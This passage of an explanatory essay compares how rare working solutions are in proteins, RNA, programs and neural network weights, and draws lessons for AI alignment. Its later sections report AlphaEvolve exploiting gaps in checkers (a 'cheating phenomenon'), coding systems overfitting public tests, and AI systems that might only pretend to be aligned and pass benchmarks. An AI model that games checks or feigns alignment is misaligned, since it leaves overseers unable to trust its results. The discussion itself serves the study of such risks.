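The two libraries differed in their codons. The second allowed only nine amino acids and favoured those that repel water, which seem to help in this task. This made successful genes about 13 times as common as in the first library, before any selection. In the terms used earlier, the change of codons changed the measure on the search space.

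The genes protect cells in fairly simple ways. Frumkin and colleagues studied four that encode small proteins and found that each switches on a stress response the cell already has. The cell then covers itself in a slimy capsule that keeps the virus from attaching. When the researchers disabled this response and screened both libraries again, they found only four protective genes. These reduce the cell's production of the surface protein that T4 attaches to, and at least two of them act as RNA, without making a protein. The screen therefore shows that new genes can often be useful inside a cell full of existing machinery, but not that random sequences often produce sophisticated enzymes.

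### Working backwards from an enzyme

Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, usually need a stable shape that holds several parts in the right places. *Modern and prebiotic amino acids support distinct structural profiles in proteins* reports that 20–50% of one library of random proteins dissolved at around body temperature, but dissolving is much easier than folding into a precise shape. According to *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase*, fully random sequences rarely fold into well-ordered, soluble structures. The enzyme in that paper came from a library of designed proteins.

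Researchers therefore often estimate how rare a particular enzyme is by starting with a working copy and measuring how much change it can withstand. Douglas Axe did this in 2004 with a section of about 150 amino acids from β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria by breaking down antibiotics such as penicillin. He replaced groups of amino acids at random, measured how many variants still gave some protection, and extrapolated to the whole section. He concluded that as few as one sequence in 10^77 might work.

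A small change in the measured tolerance changes such a figure by many orders of magnitude. For 153 positions, a density of 10^-77 means that about 31% of the choices at each position are acceptable on average, since 0.31^153 is roughly 10^-77. If the average were 40%, the density would be 10^-61, and at 50% it would be 10^-46.

The Panda's Thumb article *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007) recounts how Stephen Meyer, an advocate of intelligent design, used Axe's result to argue against evolution. Critics quoted in *Did Douglas Axe Disprove Evolution?* object that Axe began with a weakened, temperature-sensitive version of the enzyme, which mutations could easily disable. A defender replies that Axe had explained this choice. Either choice of starting enzyme can bias the result. Starting with a weak enzyme can make working sequences look too rare, while starting with a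 healthy one can make them look too common, because a healthy enzyme is more stable than it needs to be and tolerates its first few changes unusually well.

The more important objection is that unrelated proteins can perform the same function. The metallo-β-lactamases also break down these antibiotics, but Axe's experiment couldn't count them because their sequences are too different from the one he started with. Rumraket (2026) quotes Ann Gauger, a collaborator of Axe's, who describes the figure as the share of sequences with one particular structure and activity. It is therefore not an estimate of how many sequences do anything useful. An article from the Henry Center, a Christian institution, makes a similar point and adds that studies of other proteins have given far less extreme figures.

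### Why the estimates differ so much

| Task | Length | Method | Estimated density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect *E. coli* from T4, nine amino acids allowed | 50 codons | Random library | 1 in 22,000 |
| Protect *E. coli* from T4, nearly natural mix | 50 codons | Random library | 1 in 280,000 |
| Bind one antibody | Short chain | Random library | 1 in 10^6 |
| Bind ATP | 80 amino acids | Random library | 1 in 10^11 |
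| Work as part of β-lactamase | About 150 amino acids | Changes to an existing enzyme | As low as 1 in 10^77 |

The estimates differ mostly because the proteins were tested on different tasks. A suitable patch on its surface is enough for a protein to bind a molecule, whereas β-lactamase has to hold its target in position and break a chemical bond. The estimates also depend on the protein's length. If a third of the choices at each position are acceptable, the fraction of sequences that work is about 10^-24 for 50 positions and 10^-72 for 150.

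The methods also err in opposite directions. A library of 10^12 sequences can't reveal a function that only one sequence in 10^20 has, so random libraries give figures only for fairly common functions. Experiments that start with an existing enzyme can measure much rarer functions, but they test only sequences similar to that enzyme and miss unrelated ones that could do the same job. Neither method can give the density of all useful proteins, which would also depend on what counts as useful and in which organism.

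### A recent method for calculating rarity

*A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* (Miller, 2025), published in PLOS ONE in December 2025, presents a more general method, with calculations for a wide range of proteins. Brian Miller is a physicist who gives his affiliation as the Biologic Institute. He has also been research coordinator at the Discovery Institute's Center for Science and Culture, which promotes intelligent design. He had earlier defended Axe in *Protein Probability* (Miller, 2020), arguing that β-lactamase does a relatively simple job, so many other proteins should be even rarer.

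For the whole of β-lactamase, which has 263 amino acids, Miller starts with another group's measurements of how many variants still work after n changes. The share is roughly

P(n) = e^(−0.104n − 0.019n²),

which gives 19% after seven changes and 0.6% after fourteen. The n² term is there because harmful changes tend to make each other worse. Miller then takes a region that extends to 150 changes from the natural enzyme. About one random sequence in 10^74 falls inside it. If a third of changes are tolerable, the share of sequences inside the region that work is at most (1/3)^150, or about 10^-72. Multiplying the two gives a density of 10^-146. With a tolerance of one half, the result is 10^-119.

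The measurements stop at 14 changes and the region extends to 150, so most of the calculation is extrapolation. Miller acknowledges that nobody has determined how the curve behaves beyond the measurements. He also treats the density outside the region as zero, because a blind search would never find anything there. But two random sequences of this length differ in about 250 places, so almost the entire space lies outside the region. If one in 10^60 of the sequences there worked, the overall density would be about 10^-60, not 10^-146. A blind search would fail at either density, so the assumption doesn't affect that conclusion, but it does mean that 10^-146 is not a reliable upper limit on density.

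Miller argues that unrelated solutions make little difference, because biologists usually know of only ten or so separate protein families that do the same job. However, the number of families that have evolved is weak evidence of how many are possible, especially if evolution mostly produces variants of existing proteins.

Still, the general claim that specific protein shapes are extremely rare doesn't depend on Miller or Axe. Miller cites 2017 estimates by Tian and Best, who used a model of how the amino acids in related proteins vary together. The estimates range from one in 10^24 for a shape made of 35 amino acids to one in 10^126 for one made of 171.

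Critics quoted in *Is Doug Axe Right about the Rarity of Proteins?* said that Miller, in his earlier arguments, had overlooked *purifying selection*, the removal of harmful mutations in each generation. Without it, mutations pile up and proteins inevitably decay. The new paper does use experiments with selection between rounds of mutation, and in those the share of tolerable changes to β-lactamase fell to about a third and then levelled off. The enzyme has 263 × 19 = 4,997 neighbours, so if a third of them work, that makes nearly 1,700. The same tolerance that yields a density of 10^-72 therefore easily satisfies Maynard Smith's condition, at least around this enzyme.

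Miller recommends that engineers start with proteins that resemble the one they want, and says that anyone explaining how a complex protein evolved should look for nearby ancestors and a continuous path of working sequences. He and his critics disagree mainly about how often such paths exist.

### The improbability argument and the first genes

Nearby ancestors can't explain the first working molecules. Meyer's best-known argument is about these molecules, and Higgs (2026) answers it in detail in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*. Meyer considers a protein of 150 amino acids and, citing Axe, puts the chance that a random sequence works at one in 10^74. He multiplies this by one in 10^45 for getting the right chemical bond at every link, and by another one in 10^45 for getting amino acids that all have the same handedness (most amino acids come in two mirror-image forms), which gives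 one in 10^164. He allows the universe 10^140 attempts since the Big Bang, which would still be far too few.

Higgs agrees that if the chance of success is one in 10^B and there are 10^A attempts, the outcome depends on whether A is larger than B. But he thinks Meyer has the wrong value for B, because the first working molecules were probably not proteins. According to the *RNA world* theory, early life used RNA both to store information and to speed up reactions. RNA has only four letters, and one RNA molecule can serve as a template for another without help from proteins.

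RNA molecules that speed up reactions are called *ribozymes*. Researchers recently found one, QT45, that is only 45 letters long but can copy both itself and its complementary strand. There are 4^45, or about 10^27, sequences of that length, and about 30 tonnes of RNA would contain one copy of each, on average. Even a search for one exact sequence is therefore far less hopeless than Meyer's calculation suggests.

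Many different sequences can also do the same job. Higgs estimates that each of several kinds of simple ribozyme makes up about one in 10^12 or 10^13 random RNA sequences. A typical experiment starts with around 10^15 molecules, so it should contain between a hundred and a thousand ribozymes of each kind. Researchers have isolated many kinds of ribozyme from such mixtures, so working RNA sequences are common enough to turn up by chance in a test tube.

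These experiments don't settle how life began, because researchers pick out the working molecules and copy them, and both steps would have had to happen unaided in nature. Higgs also assumes a supply of RNA with the right bonds and handedness, and some way of copying it before there were any ribozymes. Chemists have shown the basic steps of such copying, but nobody has yet sustained it accurately over many generations. That is a serious gap in the theory, but it isn't evidence that working sequences are rare.

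### Climbing a rugged landscape

Once a working molecule exists, the next question is how far selection can improve it. In 2023, Papkou and colleagues mapped a small part of the fitness landscape of dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that *E. coli* needs and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. According to *Efficient Searches in Protein Sequence Space Through AI-Driven Iterative Learning*, they varied nine DNA letters that encode three neighbouring amino acids at the enzyme's active site, which gives 4^9, or about 262,000, versions of the gene. They grew bacteria carrying these versions together with trimethoprim and calculated each version's fitness from how its share of the population changed.

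*How far can you go?* reports that 17,774 of the versions, or 6.8%, were viable. This fraction is far higher than 10^-77 because Papkou and colleagues left the rest of a working enzyme unchanged. The landscape was highly rugged, with many local peaks. But Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, report that the best version was still widely accessible through series of changes that each increased fitness. They suggest that ruggedness may often make evolution less predictable without stopping it, since populations that start in the same place can climb different peaks.

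Results for other molecules are less encouraging. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, studied three proteins that control genes by attaching to short stretches of DNA. For each protein, they varied eight letters of the DNA site it binds and measured how strongly each version of the site let the protein turn down a gene for a fluorescent protein. They got reliable measurements for 32,000 to 43,000 sites per protein. Each landscape had more than 2,100 peaks, about as many as when they randomly shuffled the measurements. Only 61, 172 and 199 peaks in the three landscapes were stronger than a natural site they used for comparison.

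Westmann and colleagues then simulated populations that began at random sites and evolved stronger control one mutation at a time. Only 10%, 15% and 13% of them reached one of the high peaks, and the rest got stuck. On the shuffled landscapes, which keep the same density of strong sites but remove the relation between neighbours, the success rate was almost three times lower. The nearly threefold advantage therefore comes from the arrangement of the sites, and is equivalent to about one and a half bits of selection.

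Two variations on the simulation show that the success rate also depends on how a population climbs. The rate rose to between 18% and 21% in populations of only 100, where a slightly harmful mutation can spread by luck and let the population leave a low peak. It fell slightly when the simulation always took the steepest available step, which may lead to the wrong peak.

*The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* (Goldbach, Martin and Wagner, 2026) uses a computer model to show how much success can vary at the same density. An RNA molecule folds because some of its letters pair with others. In nature, A pairs with U, and G pairs with C or U. Goldbach and colleagues compared this rule with the nine other possible ways four letters can pair. For each rule, they predicted the shapes of all 16.8 million sequences of 12 letters, gave every shape a random fitness, and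 simulated evolution on 200 of the resulting landscapes.

Many sequences fold into the same shape, so the peaks are plateaus. Populations found the highest peak more often when it contained more sequences. Under the natural rule, more than 80% of populations reached it on average. When it covered only about 1% of all sequences, about 60% of populations still reached it under the natural rule, but only about 10% did under another rule (rule 6 in the study).

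Rule 6 does badly because its lower peaks take up more of the space, about 3.8% of all sequences compared with less than 1% under most rules. A population can drift across a plateau of equally fit sequences and try the shapes along its edge. Under most rules, the average plateau borders more than 22 other shapes, so one of them is likely to be fitter. Under rule 6 and two other rules, it borders only 10 to 14, so a population is more likely to get stuck. Across all ten rules, the highest peak's share of all peak sequences had a correlation of 0.93 with the average success rate. The percentages are a poor guide to real RNA because the model uses short molecules with randomly assigned fitness, but the results do show that density alone can't predict success.

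Experiments on how populations escape from a peak have given mixed results. The regeneration process in the previous section relies on spare copies of a gene. Li and colleagues describe a laboratory test in which *E. coli* carried either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein, under selection for a new colour. Bacteria with two copies accumulated more mutations but did not consistently evolve the colour faster, and one copy often decayed. In another experiment, populations that had first built up harmless mutations in such a gene adapted faster to selection for a new colour. A spare copy or a store of harmless variation thus gives a search more starting points, but doesn't guarantee that any of them leads to an improvement.

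Li and colleagues also warn against reading too much into laboratory maps, which usually measure one property in simplified conditions. The maps cover small regions around molecules that already work, so they can't show that every useful protein is connected to every other. Their peaks may also move when the temperature or drug dose changes.

### Searching without an intended target

Biologists can answer the improbability argument because they have tested variants of working molecules. Researchers would need similar evidence about variants of existing AI systems to justify optimism about alignment.

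Evolution's task is also easier in one respect, because any trait that helps an organism survive will do. Bacteria could survive T4 with any defence that kept the virus out, such as a capsule or fewer attachment points, and thousands of random genes provided one. If Frumkin and colleagues had looked only for an enzyme that cuts up the virus's DNA, they might well have found none. Developers want a particular property, so they can't count every surprising success as a hit. However, systems that work in very different ways might all be safe, just as unrelated enzymes can break down penicillin. Estimates based on a single design, like Axe's, would leave out the others.

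The other difference is that natural selection tests each candidate directly, by whether it survives. Protein engineers have to choose a measurement instead, and Johnston and colleagues quote a saying from the field, "you get what you screen for". For example, a test of how well a protein binds its target may also favour proteins that are easy to produce and purify. AI training is more like protein engineering than like natural selection.

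Survival in the T4 experiment did not always show that a random gene worked. Some cells in the first round survived because of mutations in their chromosomes instead. The researchers could detect these false successes because they knew that cells could survive in other ways and could retest each gene in a fresh cell. Developers who wanted to detect an AI system that was only pretending to be aligned would need a comparable way to test why it behaves well.

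A direct test also covers only the conditions in which it takes place. When Frumkin and colleagues grew T4 on bacteria with one of the protective genes, mutant viruses soon appeared. All six that they isolated infected these bacteria about ten times as efficiently as the original virus, and five had mutations in the parts that T4 uses to attach to a cell. The same gene protected the bacteria less well against these mutants. Natural selection can continue after such failures because some bacteria usually survive. Developers can recover from an AI system's failures only if they are still able to correct the system afterwards.

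## Experiments in searching for programs and molecules

*Program synthesis* is the automatic writing of computer programs that meet a requirement. The search space is the set of programs in a language. The checker can be a set of tests, a score such as speed, or a *proof verifier*, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Measuring a protein takes laboratory work, but a computer can write and run millions of programs. Researchers can therefore measure the density of a target directly and repeat the same search with a different checker.

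### How common working programs are

Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, studied programs that combine a few true-or-false inputs into one true-or-false output using the operations AND, OR, NAND (not both) and NOR (neither). With three inputs, there are 256 possible functions. Langdon and Poli tested every program of up to 13 symbols and ten million random ones at each greater length. Computing a given function takes a program of some minimum length, which is longer for harder functions. Beyond that length, the share of programs that compute the function soon levels off. The number of programs grows roughly exponentially with length, so the number that compute the function does too.

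With only two inputs, x and y, the programs can be counted by hand. If the target is XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, no program of five symbols or fewer computes it. Of the 5,120 programs with seven symbols, 16 compute it, or one in 320. One of them is (x OR y) AND (x NAND y). With nine symbols the share is 256 in 114,688, or one in 448, and for very long programs it settles at about one in 370. The share depends heavily on the language. If XOR is added as a fifth operation, two of the 20 programs with three symbols compute the target.

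Langdon and Poli found the same effect in a much harder problem, determining whether an even number of six inputs are true. They scored each program by how many of the 64 input combinations it got right. With the original four operations, about 90% of random programs scored exactly 32, and none scored above 37. Langdon and Poli concluded that the problem would be hard for any search guided by scores, because nearly all programs look equally bad. When they added XOR, the scores spread out and complete solutions turned up in random samples. If all 2^64 possible functions had been equally likely, only about one in two trillion samples of ten million programs would have contained a solution.

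Langdon later proved that the shares also converge for programs written as a plain list of instructions, like machine code. Most of these programs give the same answer whatever the input, and most of the rest compute simple functions.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, found a similar preference well outside programming. They fed random inputs into models of RNA folding, a biological clock, plant growth and financial trading, and recorded how often each output appeared. For RNA sequences of 55 letters, fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes accounted for half of all sequences. They argue that the probability of an output x has an approximate upper limit,

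P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK(x) − b),

where K(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity, based on how far a compression program can shrink its description, and a and b are constants for the system. If a is 1 and b is 0, an output of complexity 10 can have a probability of up to about one in a thousand, while one of complexity 30 can't exceed about one in a billion.

The rule applies only when the system is simple and has many more inputs than outputs. A system that Dingle and colleagues built from a table of random numbers also gave some outputs far more often than others, but the frequent outputs weren't the simple ones. The formula also gives only an upper limit on an output's probability, so some simple outputs are rare too. Complex outputs can be common as a group even if each one is rare, since a billion outputs with a probability of one in a billion each would account for every input. Simplicity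 bias therefore makes a target easier to hit only if the target is simple and few alternatives are equally simple. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists neural networks among the systems that show the bias, and the evidence for this is in the next section.

### Search led by a language model

Langdon and Poli drew their random programs from a measure that used no knowledge of programming. A language model trained on code written by people draws from a measure that gives far more weight to useful programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that combines such a model with an automatic checker.

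Their main test was the *cap set problem*. In its eight-dimensional version, each point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 6,561 points. The task is to find the largest possible set of points with no three in a line. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of the search space at around 3^1,600, or about 10^763. It is easy to check whether a proposed set obeys the rule, and its size serves as a score. FunSearch works as follows:

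1. A person writes the checker and the outline of a program that builds a set one point at a time, always adding the allowed point with the highest priority. The search changes only the function that assigns priorities, which at first treats all points alike.
2. The system picks two earlier versions of this function, favouring those with high scores and short code, and shows them to the language model.
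3. The model writes a new version.
4. The checker runs the new version and scores it. The system discards versions that crash, take too long or break the rule.
5. The system stores the rest and repeats the process. It keeps its programs in separate groups, and every four hours it clears the worst half of the groups and restarts each with a top program from a surviving group. This helps the search escape from local peaks.

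After about a million proposals, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known in eight dimensions. Only four of 140 runs found one that large.

FunSearch searched for short programs that generate sets instead of searching the 10^763 possibilities directly. Ventura and Brown recommend this approach for creative work in general. Short programs tend to produce regular objects, and in a related problem, a few lines of code generated a set of more than 200,000 items. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also noticed a symmetry in one of the programs and restricted the next search to sets that had it, which led to still better results.

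The short programs sometimes worked well on cases that had not been used to score them. In *bin packing*, a program must place items of various sizes as they arrive, using as few bins as possible. FunSearch developed a rule using only small problems. On a standard set of similar small problems, the rule used 5.3% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.8% for the usual method, which puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it. On the largest problems in the collection, the figures were 2.5% and 4.9%. However, the larger problems differed from the small ones mainly in the number of items.

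*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, which can edit whole files of code rather than a single function. A person supplies a starting program and the checker. The system shows its language models earlier programs with their scores, applies the edits the models propose, runs the result and stores it with its score. It runs easy tests first so that it wastes little time on bad programs. It needs only thousands of proposals, compared with FunSearch's millions.

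AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. To ensure that the new method was exactly right, the checker rounded its entries to whole or half numbers before testing it. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

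For most of these problems, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that themselves search. Each program gets a fixed amount of time to improve on the best object found so far. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that one slow request to a language model can then start millions of trials that each take little computation.

Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it did best when the score rose smoothly. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touched. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs because it gave credit for near misses. In another problem, AlphaEvolve searched for small sets of a particular kind and found only mediocre ones. When the researchers told it that a certain smaller size was possible, it immediately found much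 better sets and eventually reached that size. The hint changed what the language models proposed without changing the checker or the density of good sets.

The search can be wasteful. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems. In a typical 100-round run on a mathematical problem, only six steps led from the starting program to the best one. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Much of the systems' success therefore seems to come from the quality of the models' proposals, with the checker picking out the few that help.

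### Proofs that a computer can check

Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought that proving theorems was beyond FunSearch, because it is unclear how to give an unfinished proof a useful score. With only a verifier's yes or no to guide the search, a long proof seems very hard to find.

AI systems have nevertheless become very good at finding proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how he released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it.

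A long proof is easier to find than the yes-or-no answer suggests because it breaks up into smaller results, called lemmas. Lean can check each lemma separately, so a search can keep the ones it has finished, much as an attacker can guess a cipher key quickly by testing 32 bits at a time. But Lean can't identify which lemmas are worth proving, so that guidance has to come from people or from what the model has learned about mathematics. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, but Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

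The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently listed four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it could depend on a bug in Lean. The last two raise serious concerns. According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), someone could make a false proof look valid by changing one definition, and Lean's core once had a bug that its developers fixed in four hours. The reviewers therefore wrote out the hypothesis in a separate file, confirmed that the code proved that statement, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers.

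The written version of the proof is more than 250,000 pages long, and mathematicians expect to take years to understand its ideas. They can still be confident that the theorem is true, because the verifier tests for exactly the property they care about. Only the first of Buzzard's questions requires human judgement, and experts had already reviewed the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

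### Finding a molecule among 10^60

Henault et al., whose genetic algorithm found the 39-character phrase, used similar programs to search for molecules. Chemists estimate there are about 10^60 possible small organic molecules. The first test was to find three known drugs, guided by a score for how many fragments a candidate shared with the target drug. Each run examined up to 100,000 molecules, with 40 runs for each drug and method.

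How the program changed molecules mattered a great deal. One version cut and joined lines of text that describe molecules, while the other worked directly on the *molecular graph*, the pattern of atoms and bonds.

| Drug | Runs that succeeded using text | Runs that succeeded using graphs | Graphs, with a less selective starting set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib | 45% | 82% | 93% |
| Troglitazone | 0% | 100% | 70% |
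| Tiotixene | 7% | 38% | 25% |

The target was a single molecule in every case, so differences in density don't explain the gap between the methods. Cutting a line of text often leaves an unmatched bracket or some other error, and a description with an error gets no score. The text version therefore can't use many of the routes to the target that are available when working on the graph.

The graph searches also benefited from the way the program chose its 100 starting molecules. It picked them from a database of 1.6 million, leaving out those too similar to the target. The last column shows the results when it chose from only 10,000. Henault et al. calculate that, with this smaller pool, finding a given drug with 99% certainty takes between 210,000 and 1.7 million evaluations, including the initial screening.

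The second test had many possible answers, because any molecule that absorbs light strongly at a chosen wavelength would count. The program started from just 20 molecules. For 400 nanometres, all 40 runs succeeded, typically after examining 120 molecules. For 600 nanometres, 97% succeeded, typically after examining 400. For 200 nanometres, only 30% succeeded, although nearly all the other runs came close. Henault et al. suggest that fine adjustments are harder there, because shifting a short wavelength by a few nanometres requires a larger change in energy than shifting a long one by the same amount.

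### When the checker is weaker than the requirement

The light-absorption test also shows a limit of such searches. The score did not measure stability, and Henault et al. acknowledge that some of the successful molecules may be unstable. For example, some contain a group of atoms that tends to react with other copies of itself. This did not matter to the researchers, who only wanted to study the search, but a chemist who needed a usable dye would have to add stability to the checker or test for it afterwards.

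AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited such gaps, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the checker tests it only at certain points. A function that dips below zero between those points will pass, and if dipping improves the score, the search will favour it. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

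Pelleriti and colleagues measured the gap between checker and requirement in programming contests, where contestants can see their score on public tests but private tests decide the result. The researchers took programs that four systems had improved on the public tests and scored them on the private ones. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

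Tests of everyday programming have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified measures how well AI models fix real software problems by running tests on their solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A checker can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient, and a high score may reflect memory more than search.

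Even perfect tests of what a program does would miss some of what its maintainers want, such as code that other people can read and change. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified, so comparing scores on the two benchmarks doesn't show what share of test-passing code maintainers would reject. But the model still missed about half of the available score on a standard closer to what maintainers want, at a time when AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

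### How a weak checker changes the odds

Suppose one candidate in a million meets the real requirement, and the checker passes every such candidate along with one in a thousand of the others. Out of a million candidates, about 1,001 will pass, and only one of them, about 0.1%, will be acceptable.

Either a better checker or better candidates would improve this. If the checker wrongly passes only one unacceptable candidate in a billion, about 99.9% of the candidates that pass will be acceptable. A proof verifier is even more reliable, so the rarity of valid proofs hardly matters once a search has found one. If instead half of the candidates are acceptable to begin with, the original checker is enough to reach about the same percentage.

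The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are spread randomly among the candidates. A search that repeatedly optimizes for higher scores may select for those mistakes, as AlphaEvolve did, which would lower the share of acceptable results.

The searches in this section succeeded on problems that researchers chose partly because a computer could check the answers. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope. These successes are strong evidence that rarity alone doesn't prevent a search from succeeding, but weak evidence about tasks that nobody can check properly. Developers can search for AI systems that score well on alignment benchmarks, as a later section describes, but they don't know how often a misaligned system would pass. Until they do, their chance of finding an aligned system depends heavily on how common such systems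 are among the candidates that training produces.

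## How common good solutions are among neural network weights

Nobody can count the aligned systems among a network's possible weight settings, but researchers can estimate what share of those settings produces simpler behaviour, such as labelling new pictures correctly. For random weights, the estimated share is far smaller than any figure for proteins. Near the weights of a large pretrained model, it can be more than half for some tasks, under a generous definition of success.

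### Networks that fit the data and fail elsewhere

A large network can fit its training examples perfectly with countless weight settings, some of which fail badly on new examples. Huang and colleagues produced such settings on purpose in 2020 by *poisoning* the training data, or adding examples with wrong labels. A poisoned network gets the original examples right but has learned to get others wrong. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) reports that Huang and colleagues did this for two tasks, sorting points on a spiral and reading house numbers in street photographs. Ordinary training doesn't produce networks like these.

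Huang and colleagues thought that training misses the poisoned networks because they occupy so little of the weight space. For each trained network, they estimated the volume of the surrounding weight settings that keep the training loss low, and the poisoned networks had much smaller volumes. Even a slight difference in width can change the volume enormously, because it multiplies across every weight. In a network with 1,000 weights, a region that is 10% wider in every direction has 1.1^1000, or about 2.5 × 10^41, times the volume. Bad solutions could therefore outnumber good ones, as in the parody about overfitting, and still cover a far smaller share of the space.

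### Drawing weights until they fit

If volume explains why networks generalise, gradient descent should not be necessary. Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2022 with *Guess and Check*, which draws weights at random until they fit the training data. It uses no gradients, so its success on new examples depends only on the network's design and the rule for drawing weights. On very simple tasks, it generalised about as well as gradient descent.

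Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, got a different result. Their networks sorted examples into two classes, and they used at most 32 training examples because Guess and Check becomes too slow with more. A function that chose between two labels at random would fit all 32 about once in four billion draws. Guess and Check generalised worse than gradient descent, and making the network wider helped gradient descent but not Guess and Check. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set the starting weights and scaled the loss.

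*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that how well Guess and Check generalizes can depend on the network's shape. The paper studies a simplified network that multiplies several matrices together and has to reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple underlying pattern from a few measurements. As the network gets wider, Guess and Check gets worse until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This is roughly because the entries of a very wide random product are almost independent, so the measurements give no information about the rest of the table. As the network gets deeper, Guess and Check improves until it is perfect, roughly because one simple pattern tends to dominate a very deep product, so a few measurements reveal most of the table.

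The amount of training data also matters. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 possible settings. To estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and is weighted towards combinations it has seldom visited. The walk can reach networks that random drawing would never find. With training sets of 30, 300 and 600 small images, gradient descent's advantage over random drawing generally shrank as the number of images grew. That would explain why Peleg and Hein saw a large advantage. It also fits Yang and colleagues' finding, from larger training sets, that typical low-loss networks often did as well as carefully trained ones.

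Networks drawn at random can do well on new examples because random weights tend to produce simple functions, much as Dingle and colleagues found for RNA folding and other systems. Pakman and colleagues cite experiments in which some functions appeared many orders of magnitude more often than others, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. When researchers changed the setup so that random networks behaved more chaotically, this bias towards simple functions weakened and the networks generalised worse.

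Rarity affects the speed of such a search far more than the quality of its result. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo et al., 2024) shows that if a random network computes exactly the right function with probability p, the number of examples Guess and Check needs in order to generalise grows with log(1/p), not 1/p. Suppose p is one in 10^1,000. Then ln(1/p) is about 2,300, and a standard bound, ln(1/p) divided by the number of examples, limits the error to about 1% after 230,000 examples. Guess and Check might take 10^1,000 draws, which is infeasible, but the network it found would very probably be a good one. As with Lattimore and Hutter's result, this requires the examples to be a fair sample of the cases that matter.

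### The volume hypothesis

According to the *volume hypothesis*, the networks that training produces depend mainly on the loss and on how much of weight space each kind of network occupies. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe a strong form and a more realistic one. (Belrose also co-wrote the parody about overfitting.)

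In the strong form, the probability density that training ends at the weights w is proportional to

ρ(w) × e^(−L(w)),

where ρ is the density of the distribution from which developers draw the starting weights and L is the loss. Between two regions with equally low loss, training would then favour one only for its greater share of the starting distribution. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent settles quickly along steep directions and slowly along shallow ones, so within a region it does not sample evenly.

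The basin form drops the claim about what happens within a region and compares only whole basins. A basin is the set of all starting points from which training leads to the same low-loss area, much as a river basin is all the land that drains into one river. If one basin contains 90% of the starting distribution and another contains 10%, training should end in the first about nine times in ten.

### Estimating local volume

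To test these ideas, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a network's *local volume*, the chance that weights drawn from the starting distribution would land in a region around it where networks behave almost identically. The method works as follows:

1. Take a trained network and set a limit on how much its behaviour may change. The limit is usually an average of 0.01 nats of *KL divergence*, a measure of how far two sets of output probabilities differ.
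2. Pick a random direction in weight space and find the distance r at which the network's behaviour reaches the limit.
3. Repeat this for many directions, typically 100, and average r^N, where N is the number of weights. Multiplying by the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1 gives the volume of the region.
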